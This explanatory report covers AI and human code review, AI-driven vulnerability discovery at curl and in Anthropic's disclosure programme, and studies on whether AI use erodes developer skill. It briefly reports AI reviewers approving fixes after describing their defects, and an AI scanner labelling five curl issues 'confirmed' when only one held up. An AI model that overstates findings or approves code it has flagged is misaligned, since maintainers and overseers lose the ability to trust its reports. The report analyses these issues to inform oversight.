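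The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which contains a million assertions, or individual checks. The suite was written in a third language, so it could test the old and new versions in the same way.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the new version since 17 June, and according to Sumner "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined his own copy and found an unreleased version number that supports the claim. This is good evidence that the translation works in everyday use, but like a low revert rate, it doesn't rule out unnoticed failures.

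Few projects have tests this thorough and a complete older version that defines what the new one should do. The pottery seller has neither. Sumner had also written the first version of Bun and knew where a translation was likely to go wrong.

The rewrite took a few weeks of one expert's attention instead of a year of a team's work. It may not have eliminated any jobs, since Sumner says that spending a year on a rewrite was never realistic. But it suggests that the number of reviewers may not grow in proportion to the amount of code.

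### What AI reviewers catch and miss

The case for letting AI do more of the reviewing depends on how well it reviews code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested AI agents on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge. The agents weren't told that there was a bug to find.

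The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments 71.9 percent of the time. A model from five months earlier did so 47.7 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 also found 64 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Together, the reviewers and the model would catch 82 percent of all the bugs, but the reviewers' own rate of 50 percent only reflects how the researchers chose the bugs.

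The same agents' detection rates fell by as much as 25.5 percentage points on 800 pull requests from two large private code bases. Only 23 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects. Across the leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 96 percent of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56 percent. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both stated what the condition was meant to do.

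People were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, while the agents were relatively better at finding severe bugs. This fits poorly with the common assumption that AI will handle routine checks and leave the serious problems to people. Results from the private code bases fit the assumption better, since many of the bugs there required knowledge of the project.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower detection rates. The best systems it tested found about a third of known defects, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1 percent. Yet AI judges rated 78 percent of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, so a team could be quite happy with a reviewer that misses about nine defects in ten. The study tested older models, such as GPT-5.2, in simpler set-ups that worked mainly from the changed lines, so its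 results are a poor guide to what the newest agents can do. Pereira and colleagues recommend that AI agents assist human reviewers and not decide by themselves what to merge.

A November 2026 experiment comes closest to testing AI reviewers on subtle failures. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 bug fixes that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. Each model worked at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much it does before answering. These are five of the nine combinations.

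| Model and effort | Wrong fixes rejected | Correct fixes rejected | Average price per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 18 of 55 (33%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 29 of 55 (53%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 30 of 55 (55%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 12 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 28 of 55 (51%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, high | 27 of 55 (49%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

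Every combination let through at least 45 percent of the wrong fixes. In a larger collection of Django fixes that had passed the original tests, about one in six was wrong. At that rate, 83 percent of merged fixes would be correct if a team merged everything, and 91 percent if it merged only those that Opus accepted at medium effort.

AI reviewers have the same trouble with rare defects as people do. About 65 percent of the rejections by Opus at medium effort would be right if one fix in six were wrong, but only about 9 percent would be right if one in a hundred were wrong.

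Across all nine combinations, the AI described the defect that the stricter test had exposed in 257 of the 495 reviews of wrong fixes. In 111 of those 257 reviews, it approved the fix anyway. A person reading the comments could have acted on the warning, but an automatic system that checks only the verdict would have merged the code.

Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. An AI coder judged that in 32 of the 55 cases the original request didn't require what the stricter test checked, and that in only 6 it clearly did. Opus at medium or high effort rejected 5 of those 6, so the true detection rate for real defects could be well above 55 percent, but six cases are far too few to establish that. The models had probably also seen many of the official fixes in training. This didn't seem to help Opus, which approved wrong fixes more often when it could recall the official one.

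AI reviewers do worst on material that isn't ordinary code. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) studied changes to agent instruction files, the plain-language documents that tell AI agents how to behave in a repository. About 72 percent of 2,870 such changes received no substantive review from anyone. When the researchers tested whether three AI agents would raise the same 1,962 concerns that reviewers had raised, the agents raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of them.

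This doesn't mean that AI reviewers miss 96 percent of bugs. Instruction files have no tests, and many of the concerns were about whether a rule was true, necessary or out of date. One file included an instruction to use a version of a programming language that did not yet exist. The scoring was also strict, because even a sensible AI comment counted only if it made the same point as the original comment. But a careless line in an instruction file can affect everything an agent later writes, so these files are a plausible place to focus scarce human attention.

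### The price of an AI review and of a person's time

A developer on the US median salary of about $133,000 earns roughly $64 an hour, or $1.07 a minute, before benefits. The reviews by Claude Opus 5 in *Lights-off* took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 each, the same as 2.8 minutes of the developer's time. A review by Opus 5.5 costs 9.5 cents, the same as five seconds of the developer's time. At a 10 percent error rate, Lijo's formula recommended 12.3 minutes for each change, which would cost about $13 at the developer's rate.

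The prices are for different tasks, so they don't show that reviews became thirty times cheaper between the two models. But at either price, a company that now pays people to read every change could add an AI review for little extra money.

Reading and checking an AI review can cost more than the review. Claude Opus 5 wrote about six findings and more than a thousand words per pull request. If a developer spends ten minutes on them, that adds $10.70, over three times the price of the review. For 3,100 pull requests, the AI reviews would cost about $9,200 and the developer's time about $33,000. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from removing the person who reads the AI's comments, for example by having the agent that wrote the code respond to them. An owner who does that could miss defects like those in the 111 approvals that came with an accurate description of the defect.

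At He's company, spending on Claude Code alone rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, about 8 percent of the median developer's monthly pay. To cover this cost, a company might cut staff or limit its use of AI.

### Whether AI review frees people or replaces them

Pearson argues that AI should handle routine checks so that people step in only when there is a decision to make. LinearB says that one customer, the restaurant company Yum! Brands, automated 35.8 percent of its pull requests and saved 321 developer hours a month. The company could use those hours for harder reviews, or it could cut the equivalent of about two full-time jobs.

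Lijo's formula gives a reason to expect cuts in human review time. Suppose 5 percent of changes have a defect and an AI reviewer removes 72 percent of those defects, leaving 1.4 percent of changes with a defect when they reach a person. If the other numbers in Lijo's example stay the same, the optimal human review time falls from 8.9 minutes per change to about 2.5.

Even that could be too high, because the remaining defects are likely to be subtle, and they are worth looking for only when missing one could do serious harm. An owner might well pay for the search in software that moves money or controls medical equipment, but not in most internal tools or small shops. On this reasoning, people still make the hard judgments after AI review, but many owners have no reason to pay for them.

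The evidence from He's company gives some support to both sides. The total number of substantive human reviews rose, so AI review didn't make people unnecessary. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month even after AI was reviewing most of the code, so there is little sign that AI review gave people time to look closely at more of it. They may have looked harder at the changes they did comment on, but the records don't measure this.

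How much protection the company lost depends on which changes still got a careful human review. It might have lost little if the 21 percent with a substantive review at the end included nearly all the changes to payments, passwords and customer data, but it could have lost a lot if those were just the changes whose reviewers had time. He and colleagues had no measure of risk to show which was the case.

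People should be hardest to replace where a review depends on knowledge that isn't written down. In MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of the Demirer study, Demirer says AI tools can resolve bottlenecks as long as these don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Reviewing the order page takes a little of that knowledge, since someone has to know that customers' orders are private. But each time a company writes down such a rule for its AI reviewers, it has one less reason to ask a person.

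Ronacher gives a different reason for keeping people. He argues that because a machine can't be held responsible for what it ships, people will need to understand software as long as society demands that somebody answer for it. He also describes a worse outcome, in which AI writes the code, other AI systems review it, and people "rubber stamp in the morning". A company could meet a demand for accountability this way by having a few managers sign for everything, and it would then pay very few people who are able to judge the code.

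At the one company with good records, the share of code that gets a substantive human review has shrunk, but code volume has grown enough that the number of these reviews has risen so far. That may not continue. If volume tripled again and the share dropped below 7 percent, the number of substantive reviews would fall.

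## Security audits, vulnerability reports and the labour of repair

A vulnerability that gets past review can stay in a product for years, and the first person to notice it may be an attacker. The product's owner can pay people to search for vulnerabilities sooner by commissioning a security audit or offering a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reports one. The search used to be the slow and expensive part, but AI models have made it cheap. Too few people are now available to sort the reports and repair the code, and many of those who do this work are volunteers.

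### How an audit runs and what it costs

The owner and the auditor first agree on a scope, meaning which parts of the software to examine and how closely. The pottery shop's scope might include accounts, orders and payments but not the blog. The auditor then reads the code and tests the running shop, for example by creating two customers and checking that neither can see the other's orders. The audit report ranks each vulnerability by severity and explains how to reproduce and repair it. After somebody makes the repairs, the auditor retests the shop to confirm that they work, since an owner who skips the retest has to rely on the repairer's assurance.

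Specialist firms do much of this work, but some auditors work alone. In *Auditing iOS Apps Written With AI*, Drobinin offers to spend three to five days reading an AI-built iPhone app and deliver a ranked report with the rough cost of each repair. Drobinin doesn't publish a price, but at the US median wage for an information security analyst, about $60 an hour, the labour would cost roughly $1,400 to $2,400. A contractor would need to charge more to cover taxes and weeks without clients. The owner still couldn't be sure the audit had found everything, since all 30 hired reviewers in the 2013 experiment missed something.

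Auditors use AI too. In early June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits finished a week's work on curl, a widely used program and code library for transferring data over networks, apparently with help from OpenAI's models. The engineer listed 22 issues. A week later the curl team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability, according to a *Daniel's week* email of June 12, 2026 from Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer.

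An audit client pays for the auditor's time, whether or not the auditor finds anything, and the auditor discards false alarms before the client sees the report. A bounty pays only for results, but it looks cheaper than it is because the project has to sort the reports itself. Curl's bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026 and paid just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, according to Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, and earlier posts. Curl received almost 600 reports. If each took two hours to assess, the sorting was worth about $77,000 at the median US developer's wage. An outside programme, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards, but curl's own maintainers did the sorting.

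A bounty also can't guarantee that anyone has looked at a particular part of the software. Bounty hunters look where they expect to find vulnerabilities, so they may never open the pottery shop's order page.

### Vulnerability rates in AI-written code

The widely quoted claim that 40 percent of AI-written code is vulnerable comes from a 2021 test by Pearce and colleagues. They gave an early version of GitHub Copilot 89 programming scenarios and found vulnerabilities in about 40 percent of the 1,689 programs it produced. They had built the scenarios around the most dangerous known types of weakness, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable, and programmers have since moved on to other models.

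Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, used a similar method on newer models. Four versions of Claude wrote Python code for 26 prompts covering nine dangerous types of weakness, and two static analysers checked the results. The analysers raised at least one warning on 46 percent of first drafts by Opus 4.8, the best of the four, and on 69 percent of those by Haiku 4.5.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested complete web applications built by two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.8 and the other GPT-5.5. Each agent built 100 applications twice, once from a plain request and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Scanners analysed the code and probed the running applications. After Andročec set aside 832 likely false alarms, 6,721 warnings remained, about 17 per application.

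These papers cite two studies that put the numbers in context. In BaxBench, an earlier benchmark, roughly half of the working server programs that AI models wrote were exploitable. In a survey of 7,703 public files whose authors credited them to AI, about 12 percent had a detectable weakness.

| Code tested | How researchers looked for faults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early GitHub Copilot, risky scenarios | Checks for known weaknesses | About 40% of programs vulnerable |
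| Several models, server programs (BaxBench) | Working attacks | About half of working programs exploitable |
| Public files credited to AI | Static analysis | About 12% of files with a weakness |
| Four Claude models, risky prompts | Two static analysers | 46–69% of first drafts with a warning |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, whole applications | Static analysis and automatic probing | About 17 warnings per application |

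These rows can't show whether AI-written code has become safer since 2021, because they measure different things. The survey of public files probably has the lowest rate because its files contained code for ordinary tasks, while the prompts in the first and fourth rows were designed to provoke mistakes. Neither 2026 test measured how often an attacker could exploit the code, which is what an owner most needs to know.

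The security paragraph added in Andročec's experiment cut the number of warnings per application by about a third with both agents. It also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications relied on, partly because the agents added login systems to applications that had no users. An auditor would therefore have fewer faults to find in the new code but more outside code to check. One of the requirements was that users should be able to act only on their own data, but scanners can easily miss violations of this rule, such as the one in the pottery shop's order page.

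### From a warning to a vulnerability

A scanner's warning doesn't prove that an attacker could reach the fault or do harm with it. Of the 699 high-severity warnings in Andročec's experiment, 542 concerned third-party packages with published vulnerabilities, and an application can include such a package without using the faulty part. Andročec did not confirm that any of the 6,721 warnings identified an exploitable fault. This is a limit of the method, and the applications may well have had serious flaws.

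AI models that search for vulnerabilities can reason about what code does, so they should raise fewer false alarms than scanners, but they can still overstate what they find. In May 2026 somebody with access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model not then public, used it to scan curl, and it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts that, after several hours of work, the curl team accepted one of them, as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described.

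Anthropic's own figures look far better. It hired six outside security firms to check what its models found in open-source software, and by November they had judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real. Part of the gap comes from Anthropic's definition of "real", which includes duplicates of known problems and faults that the maintainers don't intend to fix (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The firms also reviewed the findings that looked most serious first, so the rate may be lower for the rest. Curl is also an unusually hard target because people have been searching it for flaws for decades.

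### Reports are growing faster than repairs

Anthropic's programme provides the best public record of what happens when searching for vulnerabilities takes little human labour. Its models produce candidate vulnerabilities. One of the six firms tries to reproduce each candidate, judges how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for the raw findings instead, and Anthropic sends those without an independent check. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates by 2 November. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and Anthropic says this human review limits the pace.

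Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the same counts in May, so the two dates can be compared.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

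The number of unpatched reports tripled over 23 weeks, even though the share with a patch doubled. Maintainers received about 149 reports a week in that period and patched about 23. At that rate of patching, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

The true backlog is probably smaller than 4,458. Well over half of the reports went out without an independent check, so some are false alarms. Maintainers also fix some faults without announcing it, and decide that others aren't worth fixing. Many of the reports were also recent. But even in May, when maintainers had far fewer reports to deal with, several asked Anthropic to slow down, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges.

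Anthropic said at that time that a serious bug took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only the 75 patched bugs out of 530, so it is a poor guide to how long the others would wait. It also seems to conflict with Stenberg (2026), who says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that a fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a problem. Both could be right, since a report can spend most of the two weeks waiting for somebody to read it.

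Delay creates more work for maintainers because several people running similar tools on the same project find the same faults, and a maintainer has to read each report to discover that it is a duplicate. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public findings and found 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

A long queue is also riskier than it used to be. By convention, a finder keeps a vulnerability private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this delay now protects users less, because AI agents can work out an attack from small public clues. If so, projects would have to release fixes sooner with the same number of people.

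Most of this work repairs code written by people, much of it before AI coding tools existed. But the specialists who can judge flaws in old code are often the ones who could judge flaws in AI-written code, so the backlog leaves them less time for AI-written code. AI coding also adds to the backlog. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), which draws on a Linux Foundation report, links AI coding tools to more unfixed security problems and more work updating software components.

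### What happened at curl

Curl has perhaps 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and most online services. No company owns it. Stenberg can work on it full time because some companies buy support contracts. A security team of seven experienced maintainers handles the vulnerability reports.

In the first years of curl's bug bounty, more than 15 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. Many of the new reports were AI-written nonsense about functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened. According to LWN, a news site for open-source developers, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried a form that asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried banning users, who could open new accounts, and public ridicule, which helped a little.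 At the end of January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports, to remove the incentive to send bad ones.

The curl project also left HackerOne, which had hosted its bounty, for GitHub's reporting system, but went back in March because GitHub's system lacked features the team needed. By then, nearly all reports still showed signs of AI use, but they had become detailed and often correct. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities returned to about 15 or 16 percent, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*. By May, more than one report was arriving each day, twice the rate of 2025.

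Better reports meant more work. A project that receives one report every two days and confirms 5 percent of them has about nine vulnerabilities a year to repair, while one that receives a report a day and confirms 15 percent has about 55. For each vulnerability, the team must write a patch, trace when the flaw first appeared, prepare a public advisory and discuss these with the person who found it. The team must also answer the 85 percent of reports that are not confirmed, and a well-written report that is wrong takes longer to reject than an obvious fake. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on reports, in weeks that were already 50 hours or longer, and his wife voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

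In July the project closed its reporting form for the whole month. The maintainers went back to working on new features and on parts of the code that had been neglected, and *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that they felt relief within days. Companies with support contracts kept their usual service, so the closure gave other companies that depend on the software a reason to buy a contract, but none did. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried, though some may have been unaware of the pause or unable to approve a contract within a month.

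The curl team expected many reports when the form reopened, but only seven came in the first week, including one real vulnerability of low severity, according to the *Daniel's week* email of 8 August. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic used an AI scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. The report included a complete set-up for reproducing the problem, and the team confirmed it within hours. The team cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out sooner. Had the same report come in early July, it might have had to wait a month, so the pause was riskier than it looked in August.

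In its largest change, made on 26 October, the project began asking people to report vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. It keeps only the serious ones private. More than 90 percent of recent submissions fell below the threshold for serious. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share it. However, attackers can also read about minor flaws before users have the fix.

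The curl team considered ignoring low-severity reports, but the rules of the CVE programme, which maintains the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, make that difficult. If a project refuses to list a real vulnerability, the person who reported it can appeal, and somebody else may list it. One such appeal concerned a bug that curl had fixed in December 2025. The organisation handling the appeal asked the team for its reasons three times between February and June before agreeing with the team.

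### Which steps still need people

AI tools now contribute to nearly every stage of this work, though not equally.

| Step | What AI tools can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Most of the searching | Choose what to search |
| Reproduce it | Often supply a working demonstration | Check that it reflects normal use |
| Judge the impact | Suggest a severity | Decide whether real users are at risk |
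| Repair it | Draft a patch | Choose a change that breaks nothing else |
| Tell users | Draft an advisory | Agree on its content and timing with the finder |
| Install the fix | Help with testing | Decide when to update a working system |

At curl, judging a bug's impact has been the hardest task to hand over. The library has hundreds of options, and AI tools look for unexpected behaviour by trying combinations that no real program would use. They can find a real bug that no attacker could exploit. To dismiss it with confidence, a maintainer needs to know how other software uses curl, and little of that information is in curl's own code.

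AI has made progress in repairing code, but its repairs can add faults. In Surikov's experiment, models rewrote their code using analysers' warnings and another model's comments. Warnings fell by 57 percent on average, but 18 percent of the repairs introduced at least one new type of warning. Stenberg says that AI-written patches for curl are often useful but usually incomplete. A patch also has to work on more than 110 operating systems without changing behaviour that existing programs rely on. After the project publishes a fix, outsiders use AI to search it for anything the team missed, which catches mistakes but produces more reports.

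AI has also prevented some of this work. Scans by several AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and AI reviewers catch some new faults before anyone merges them. Stenberg says the AI reviewers help human reviewers but don't replace them.

Companies that own their code can patch vulnerabilities much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks of May, customers of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the ones Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups probably had different kinds of flaws. But Anthropic's explanation is that the companies were fixing their own code, while the open-source fixes usually depended on volunteers. This suggests that much of the delay comes from who is available to do the work.

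### Who pays the maintainers

Money has mostly gone to finding and sorting vulnerabilities. Bounties pay for discovery, and Anthropic's six firms confirm findings and write reports. Anthropic also supports Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process and triage the reports they receive. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes another pilot, in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This saves maintainers a lot of reading but still leaves them with an average of about 16 reports per project to act on.

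Paying for triage alone would lengthen the queue of confirmed reports waiting for patches. If a security specialist needs one day to review a finding, the 6,376 reviews in Anthropic's programme would have taken about 28 person-years, and the remaining 31,590 candidates would take about 137 more. At the median US wage for security analysts, the remaining reviews would cost roughly $17 million, which a large AI company could afford. If most of the findings were real, maintainers, who have patched 629 so far, would then have tens of thousands of confirmed reports to deal with.

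Some money does go to repair work. Curl's support contracts pay for maintainers who do all parts of the job. In September the project also prepared to sell three old versions of curl with more than a hundred security patches added, according to the *Daniel's week* email of September 5. The newest version is free, so customers are paying to avoid the trouble of upgrading. Paid repair work like this could support skilled people, but it depends on a famous product and a maintainer willing to sell.

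Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, reports a warning by ACM (a society for computing professionals) authors that AI coding tools add review work while many projects have no reliable funding for upkeep. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey in which low-quality AI contributions were heaviest on large projects, whose maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern.

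Relying on volunteers to maintain software can cause widespread harm. In October 2026 a large number of websites went down because of trouble with PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 percent of sites. Quintin (2026), in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, writes that a small number of volunteers maintain PHP in their free time, and argues that corporations should contribute money and staff. Companies that sell products in the EU have some reason to do so, since the Cyber Resilience Act will make them responsible for handling vulnerabilities in what they sell. But a company that uses free software benefits from a repair whoever pays for it, so each has reason to wait for another to pay.

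It is also unclear how long the extra work will last. Old code contains a limited number of flaws, and Stenberg noticed that new ones slowly became harder to find as his team fixed those from the early AI scans. A specialist who trains for this work could find the backlog mostly gone in a few years. But better models keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, as happened with curl in September, and developers are adding new code faster than ever. In October, Stenberg expected no decrease for at least several months.

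## Whether review and repair work builds or erodes skill

The seven maintainers who sort curl's vulnerability reports learned to judge them by working on its code for a long time. Paid work on AI-written code could train more people like them, or it could leave existing experts out of practice. In the best experiment so far, developers who used an AI assistant learned less from a programming task than developers who worked without one. But about half of the AI users learned roughly as much as the developers without AI, and most of these kept trying to understand the code themselves.

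### What catching subtle failures takes

Catching subtle failures requires knowledge of the system, a sense of how code tends to fail, and practice in diagnosis, or working back from a symptom to its cause. In the pottery shop, a reviewer who knows the system knows that each order belongs to one account. A reviewer with a sense of how code fails knows that programmers often check whether a visitor has logged in but forget to check what that visitor may see. Practice in diagnosis helps a reviewer who sees a stranger's order trace it to the missing check.

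Reviewers' knowledge of the system seems to matter a lot. *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) cites research at Microsoft in which reviewers' earlier experience with a file noticeably affected how useful their comments were. It also cites a study in which parts of a program were more likely to have defects if their reviewers lacked experience of both writing and reviewing code. The second finding is only a correlation, and neglect of those parts could explain both the inexperienced reviewers and the defects.

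To learn these things, people have to work out answers for themselves on varied cases and then find out whether they were right. Reviewers have most trouble with the last step. A reviewer who objects to a change soon hears from its author, but one who approves a faulty change hears nothing unless someone finds the fault and traces it back to the review.

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 changes a year, and 1 percent of them have a subtle failure. If the reviewer finds 40 percent of these failures, about the rate in Dissanayake's experiment, they catch four and miss six. If colleagues trace a third of the missed failures back to the review, the reviewer gets two lessons a year about what they tend to overlook.

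### How the kinds of paid work compare

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how the work runs.

| Work | Effort to find the answer | Variety of cases | Feedback on what the person missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review with comments | Moderate to high | Mostly one code base | Rare and late |
| Silent approval | Often very little | Mostly one code base | Almost none |
| Cleanup, with a person diagnosing the fault | High | High | Only if the client comes back |
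| Cleanup, with an AI agent diagnosing the fault | Low | High | Only if the client comes back |
| Security audit | High | High | Rare, unless somebody else finds more |
| Triage and repair of reported vulnerabilities | High | One code base, many kinds of fault | Frequent |

Diagnosing a broken system teaches well because you can check each guess by trying a fix. If a freelancer blames the wrong line for the pottery shop's crash, the page keeps crashing. But a freelancer who repairs only the discount code doesn't learn about the order page this way, and may overlook the same flaw in the next shop. Freelancers also rarely stay long enough to know any one system well.

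Unlike ordinary review, triaging vulnerability reports shows maintainers real defects that earlier reviewers missed, usually with an explanation. At curl's 2026 pace of about 55 confirmed vulnerabilities a year, a maintainer sees roughly one such defect a week. False reports are also useful practice, because the maintainer has to work out why a plausible claim is wrong. But an exhausted maintainer may have little time to learn from either kind of report.

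Silent approval is the worst of these for learning, and it nearly tripled in volume at He's company.

### What developers learned with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 developers who used Python at least once a week. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once.

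After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran, then fetch records and handle any missing ones. Half of the participants had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Shen and Tamkin asked both groups to work as fast as they could, then gave them a 14-question quiz to complete without AI.

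The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, but the paper also reports it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.738 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77 percent of the AI group. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

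People at every level of experience learned less with AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. However, everyone in that group completed the second task, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is finding and explaining errors in code, and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. If the pattern holds up, it is bad news for oversight, because reviewers need debugging skill to catch errors in code that looks right.

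### Errors as lessons

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by hitting errors and fixing them. The median participant without AI encountered three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Many errors were typing mistakes, but participants had to understand Trio to fix some of them. For example, Python gives a warning when a program sets up an operation and never waits for it to run. To fix this, a participant had to learn how Trio handles waiting, which was on the quiz.

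This supports the idea that repair work can train people, since a repairer works on errors all day. But the trial didn't vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI. The group without AI also spent more time writing code, which may have helped as much. The errors in the trial also produced error messages, unlike the one in the pottery shop's order page.

To see how people in the AI group had worked, the researchers watched screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns.

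| How the participant used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
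| Repeatedly had AI debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly above the group without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 percent. The groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the patterns may not have caused the scores. For example, someone who already half understood Trio would have had less need to hand the work to the AI.

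The last row is the most relevant to cleanup. These participants were repairing code but left the diagnosis to the AI, and they were the slowest and scored the lowest. A freelancer who pastes each error message into an AI tool until a client's page works may have a similar experience. Struggling participants may have asked for the most help, so the low score doesn't prove that AI debugging stopped them from learning. Still, a growing number of repair jobs will provide little training if AI does the diagnosing.

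### How far the trial applies to oversight work

The whole exercise took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. The quiz measured what participants had just learned about one library, Trio, while expertise takes years to build. Participants also had less reason to learn Trio than if their jobs had depended on it.

Participants in the trial had to type questions to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and bring its answers into their own files. Shen and Tamkin expect today's coding agents to reduce learning further because they require even less from the user. That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

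Participants in the trial wrote a program rather than reviewing one, which is the trial's largest difference from oversight work. No group got help from a person, so the trial also can't show whether people learn less with help from AI than with help from a colleague.

Anthropic supported the research and sells coding tools, so it had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

### Whether reviewing AI code teaches more than writing code

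A reviewer can read far more code in a day than anyone could write, and so sees more ways of solving a problem. The reviewer can also ask an AI system about any line for as long as they like, whereas a human author may be too busy to explain a choice. On this view, a junior developer who spends a week reviewing AI code could learn faster than one who spends it writing a single feature.

Older research on code review gives this some support. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) describes studies in which knowledge passes both ways between authors and reviewers. It also notes that the five studies it discusses neither define "learning" properly nor use such terms consistently, so they are weak evidence about skill. Students in *AI-Assisted Code Review as a Scaffold for Code Quality and Self-Regulated Learning* (2026) said that an AI reviewer had helped them learn.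 But the AI was commenting on the students' work, the reverse of a person checking an AI's work.

The most direct test is *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), in which 54 computer science students built a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited the files, so their work was mostly writing requests and reviewing the edits. The other half used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program themselves. None of the students knew they would later be asked questions about the code.

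The students with the agent built a more accurate game in less time but understood it much less well, with an effect size above 0.8, a little larger than in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Everyone then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better, but they did worse after the researchers adjusted for the better code they had started from.

Careful review helped somewhat. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78 percent on the questions, compared with 66 percent for those who accepted everything at once and 62 percent for those who moved on to the next request. But there were only seven careful reviewers, and they knew more to begin with. They still scored lower on average than students who had written their own code.

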